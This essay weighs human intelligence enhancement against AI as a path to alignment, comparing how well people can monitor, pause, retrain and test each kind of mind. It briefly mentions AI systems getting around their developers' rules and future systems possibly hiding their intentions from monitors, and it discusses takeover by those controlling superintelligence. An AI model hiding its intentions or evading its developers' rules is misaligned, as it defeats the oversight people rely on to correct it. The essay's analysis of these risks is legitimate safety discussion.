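Yudkowsky and Soares now call the enhancement they want "modest", but it is modest only in comparison with superintelligence. They want people one or two steps beyond von Neumann, which is further than anyone is known to have reached. Choosing among ten embryos with current polygenic scores adds about 7 IQ points at best, so the proposal would probably need iterated embryo selection, extensive gene editing or another equally untried method.

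Genetic selection avoids part of the danger. Yudkowsky's main example in 2008 was an upload, whose engineers would have to rearrange a mind that had already developed. Selection uses variants that healthy people already carry, and the whole brain develops with them from the start. A laboratory could also select against the risk of mental illness. But no one has carried so many of these variants at once, and researchers could learn how such a person turns out only by waiting for one to grow up.

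An enhanced person could also be sane and still dangerous. Yudkowsky asked how much damage an evil augmented human could do, and whether that person would be "creative enough to build their own recursively self-improving AI". If so, enhancing people could lead to the disaster it was meant to prevent.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that it is reasonable to worry about a power grab, but they now think this problem is manageable if the people are visibly altruistic to begin with, their intelligence rises slowly, and they work in a well-designed institution. The first condition makes sense for adults, but the strongest enhancement methods act on embryos, which have no record of altruism to judge. The institution could choose which of them to employ once they grew up, but it could not have used altruism to decide whom to enhance, and the applicants it rejected would be just as intelligent.

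### Millidge and kh on whose values are safer

Millidge thinks enhanced humans would be harder to align than AI. In the essay that contains his timeline, he starts with what people already know about one another. They want power and status, some clever people are expert deceivers, and power tends to corrupt those who get it. This extends the Gannis objection that people carry dangerous drives from their evolution, but most of Millidge's case is about how much control people have over each kind of mind:

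| What people might want to do | With an AI | With an enhanced person |
|---|---|---|
| Read its thoughts | Monitor its written reasoning or internal activity, perhaps without its knowledge | Use crude brain scans, which the person notices |
| Undo a mistake | Pause it or go back to a saved version | Impossible |
| Test it thoroughly | Run copies through many different situations | Observe one life, once |
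| Correct its values | Retrain it or edit its internal workings | Teach, persuade or punish |
| Control what it learns | Choose the training data | Limited, since children find other sources and may reject what adults tell them |
| Repeat a success | Copy it exactly | Impossible, since even clones would develop differently |
| Try a new design | Train another model | Wait about 20 years |

Millidge argues that if people cannot align a mind they can control this closely, they have no hope of aligning one they can control far less. Neuroscience might eventually supply the missing tools, but anyone who could read, save and edit brains that well could probably use that knowledge to upload a mind or build an AGI, and would have less need of enhanced children.

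The LessWrong writer kh replied with *Positives of a future with human capability improvement over an AI future*, a list of the human path's advantages that deliberately leaves out those of AI. kh's central argument is that similar minds tend to have similar values. If a mind's values change gradually as its structure and upbringing change, and people today have fairly good values, then slightly altered people raised in slightly altered societies should too. With AI, both the structure and the upbringing change a great deal at once.

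Familiarity would also help, because people have long experience of raising children, and voters can imagine a million Einsteins more easily than a million AIs. Enhanced people would join existing families, universities and governments. They would need the same air and food as everyone else, and many of the same laws. In kh's example, a law that stops people from cheating the parents of a genetically selected genius would probably protect the Amish too.

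Much of this is compatible with Millidge's argument. He asks how well people could correct bad values, while kh asks how likely bad values are, and the danger depends on both. Suppose 1 percent of enhanced people have dangerous values that nobody can detect, while a new AI has a 20 percent chance of dangerous aims and tests catch nine out of ten such cases. The AI then has a 2 percent chance of being dangerous and passing its tests, twice the figure for an enhanced person. If its chance of dangerous aims were 5 percent instead, the 2 percent would fall to 0.5 percent, and the AI would be safer than the person. Neither Millidge nor kh has real figures for these probabilities.

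They do disagree about where values come from. Millidge thinks that the moral values people most want to pass on are mainly cultural and carried by language, so an AI that learns from human writing can acquire them. Language models understand a great deal about morality, which supports him. But understanding human values, though necessary for alignment, is clearly not enough. A swindler can understand honesty, and AI systems that discussed ethics fluently in 2026 still sometimes got around the rules their developers had set.

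They also disagree about how values change over time. Millidge points out that moral values have shifted so much through history that many earlier societies would regard the present one as a failure, and he expects enhanced people's values to drift as well. kh answers that people can change their values for good reasons, by learning more and reflecting, and that this differs from having something else replace them. Millidge anticipated this reply and asks why, if whatever enhanced people conclude is right by definition, we shouldn't say the same of AI. To answer him, kh has to return to the claim that a mind similar to ours is more likely to reflect in a way we would accept.

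kh has the stronger case on timing. Millidge writes that the only potential advantage of enhanced humans is that they will come later, which gives people time to prepare. kh distinguishes arriving later from changing slowly. If each generation takes 20 years, people can respond to one before creating the next. Millidge expects the first births to give 10 to 20 years' warning, which is a benefit of slow growth as well as of a late start.

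### One dangerous person in a thousand

Millidge counts human variety as a disadvantage, because every person would have to turn out well, while a developer needs to get an AI right only once before copying it. But variety also protects people. If 1,000 enhanced researchers each have an independent 1 percent chance of being dangerous, some almost certainly will be, about ten on average, but they will almost certainly be a minority. With 1,000 copies of a single AI that has the same 1 percent chance, there is a 99 percent chance that all of them are safe and a 1 percent chance that all of them are dangerous.

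Which option is safer depends on how much harm one individual can do. Variety is safer if 990 decent people can restrain ten others, but the copies are safer if one person working in secret can build a catastrophic AI. A halt on AI would reduce that second risk by keeping the necessary computers out of the person's reach, at least while dangerous AI still needed a large data centre.

One commenter on kh's list is comfortable with 1 percent of enhanced people being psychopaths, since the others could deal with them and psychopaths would not want an AI to kill them either, but thinks 10 percent would be rather high. Millidge, who uses the 10 percent figure, argues that developers can switch off or retrain an AI that seems to be plotting, but a decent society cannot do anything similar to a child. It would have to wait until the person had done something wrong, which might be too late. kh does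 not address this problem.

The protection is also weaker if the enhanced people resemble one another. Benson-Tilsen worries that an early group might form a close community, make the same mistakes and fail to correct them, while everyone else trusted it too much. Iterated selection would increase the resemblance if a laboratory produced thousands of embryos from a few cell lines and ranked them all with the same polygenic score.

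### How far each argument reaches

Millidge and kh partly have different degrees of enhancement in mind. kh's argument from similar minds works best for small changes, and kh notes that brain size and the existing stock of useful genetic variants would at first limit how far biological enhancement could go. Millidge imagines as many as 10 million enhanced births a year, with IQs that could eventually pass 300. The similarity argument is much weaker for such people, and so is the claim that they are "pre-aligned". The enhanced researchers that Yudkowsky and Soares want would fall somewhere in between. There would probably be few enough of them for other people to monitor, but they would already be outside the observed human range.

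Millidge's argument depends on AI staying readable and under its developers' control, which was only partly true in 2026. If future systems learn to hide their intentions, the first row of his table loses most of its value. Pausing, copying and restoring would still work on copies the developer controls, but not on an AI running on someone else's computers.

Many of kh's other points depend only on change being slow, which would give governments time to legislate and ordinary workers time to adapt. People would get much the same benefit if companies released one slightly better AI every 20 years. But slow AI requires an agreement that someone could break, whereas enhancement is slowed whether or not anybody cooperates, because enhanced children take years to grow up.

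An upload would start with human values, and its operators could pause, copy and restore it, so several of Millidge's objections would not apply. But it might also run very fast, which would remove the slowness that kh relies on. A commenter on MIRI's 2024 update worries that even the nicest person, raised to superintelligence and left running for millions of subjective years, could destroy everyone by accident. The commenter considers uploading many people and enhancing them all gradually, so that none gets far ahead, but doubts that ordinary people could control them. Others in the discussion reply that such minds would also be far better at foreseeing accidents.

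### Would smarter people build AI sooner?

All this assumes that enhanced people would work on safety. In *HIA and X-risk part 1*, Benson-Tilsen argues that more intelligence would reduce the risk from AI overall, even though some of it would go into building AI. His shortest argument is the reversal test, which Bostrom and Toby Ord devised to detect status quo bias. Anyone who thinks increasing something would be harmful should ask whether decreasing it would help. If not, they need a reason to believe the present amount is best.

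Benson-Tilsen says that making people less intelligent would not reduce the risk from AI, and he finds it implausible that today's level is ideal. He concludes that more intelligence would probably help, but does not claim to have proved it.

His first step is less obvious than it looks. A less intelligent civilisation might have taken another century to invent AI, but it would also have taken longer to work out alignment, and it is hard to know which delay would matter more. In his second essay, Benson-Tilsen raises the further objection that institutions have adapted to people as they are now, so a sudden change could weaken their ability to regulate dangerous technology. That would explain why the present level is safer than a higher one, without relying on coincidence. The objection applies mainly to fast change, because institutions could adapt again over several generations.

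A better argument is that good results usually take more understanding than bad ones. Surgery, for example, requires knowing where to cut and what to do next, not just how to use a knife. It is probably easier to build some powerful AI than one with good aims. Developers can learn from many failed attempts at making AI powerful, but alignment may have to work the first time, so it depends more on careful thought. Benson-Tilsen also expects smarter developers to recognise the danger sooner. And if millions of geniuses were already curing diseases, companies would find it harder to justify building AI for that purpose.

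Recognising the danger might not be enough, however. Senior scientists at AI companies contributed to the September 2026 warning about an intelligence explosion, and their companies are still building the technology. A commenter on Dai's post argues that today's geniuses mostly do not work on alignment and have done more to advance dangerous AI than safe AI. This commenter thinks the simplest prediction is that more geniuses would speed everything up and bring the same outcome sooner. A commenter on Benson-Tilsen's second essay says that millions of people have IQs above 145 and almost none of them are trying to reduce the risk from AI.

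Suppose that, at the present pace, dangerous AI is 10 years away and a solution to alignment is 20 years away. If enhanced people double the speed of both, AI arrives in 5 years and the solution in 10, so AI still comes first. If a halt stops AI development completely, the same doubling delivers the solution in 10 years, before any dangerous AI. This is the best reason for halting AI before enhancing people, as Yudkowsky and Soares insist.

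The speed-up might not be equal, and Benson-Tilsen lists reasons to expect AI development to gain more:

- Developers can divide their work among many people, test ideas quickly and combine the ones that succeed. Alignment researchers often have to understand one obstacle before they can even see the next.
- AI companies can offer money and status, while the benefits of alignment are distant and shared by everyone.
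- Alignment may depend more on patience, humility and good judgement, which IQ tests do not measure and embryo selection for IQ would not target.

He compares the last problem to giving a three-year-old an adult's strength without an adult's self-control. Laboratories could also try to select for personality, but scientists understand its genetics less well, and parents or governments might want traits such as obedience. If he is right about all three, moderately enhanced people would mostly speed up AI, and only the rare people far above today's best would make much difference to alignment. Open access to enhancement would produce many moderately enhanced people before anyone reached that higher level.

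### Who gets enhanced, and who controls AI

Benson-Tilsen assumes open access to enhancement because he thinks that limiting it to people of good character would be largely unworkable and very hard to defend ethically. He also sees wide access as a safeguard, since a capable majority could restrain a dangerous minority. Yudkowsky and Soares instead write about a carefully managed team. A small team is easier to supervise but could seize power more easily, while a large enhanced population spreads power but makes a halt on AI harder to enforce.

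Much of this would depend on price at first. One participant in the discussion of kh's list thinks that a strong method could eventually cost $5,000 to $25,000, less than some parents now pay for embryo testing, because none of its ingredients has to be expensive. Covering the roughly 4 million births a year in the United States would then cost $20 billion to $100 billion annually. The participant also suggests government vouchers that parents could spend as they chose, so that officials would not decide which genes children should have.

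Enhancement seems unlikely to divide people permanently into two classes in the first few generations. Adoption would be gradual and visible, parents would want different things, and chance and upbringing would still make enhanced children differ widely from one another. But early advantages could add up, especially if wealthy families used each new method ten years before everyone else.

Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics* makes the harsher charge of eugenics in its title. That charge has more force against a government that breeds people for a purpose than against parents who make their own choices. Yudkowsky and Soares do not call for compulsion, but they discuss a "crack team of genetically engineered supergeniuses". It is hard to see how anyone could plan such a team without planning children's careers before they were born.

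AI could concentrate power much faster than human enhancement could. Forethought lists a takeover by the people who control superintelligence among the dangers of an intelligence explosion. A company that owns the best AI can copy it at once and own all the copies. Enhanced children would grow up in many families and countries, and nobody would own them. kh adds that people stay expensive to raise and feed, so workers of average ability would probably remain employable for a long time. They might not if AI could do their work for less than the cost of their food.

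That difference narrows if a state runs the enhancement programme. A government that raised and educated the children could try to make them loyal, but it would have to wait 20 years to find out whether it had succeeded. It also could not count on them to choose alignment research. If one in ten did, a team of 1,000 would require 10,000 enhanced children, and the other 9,000 could work on other things, including AI.
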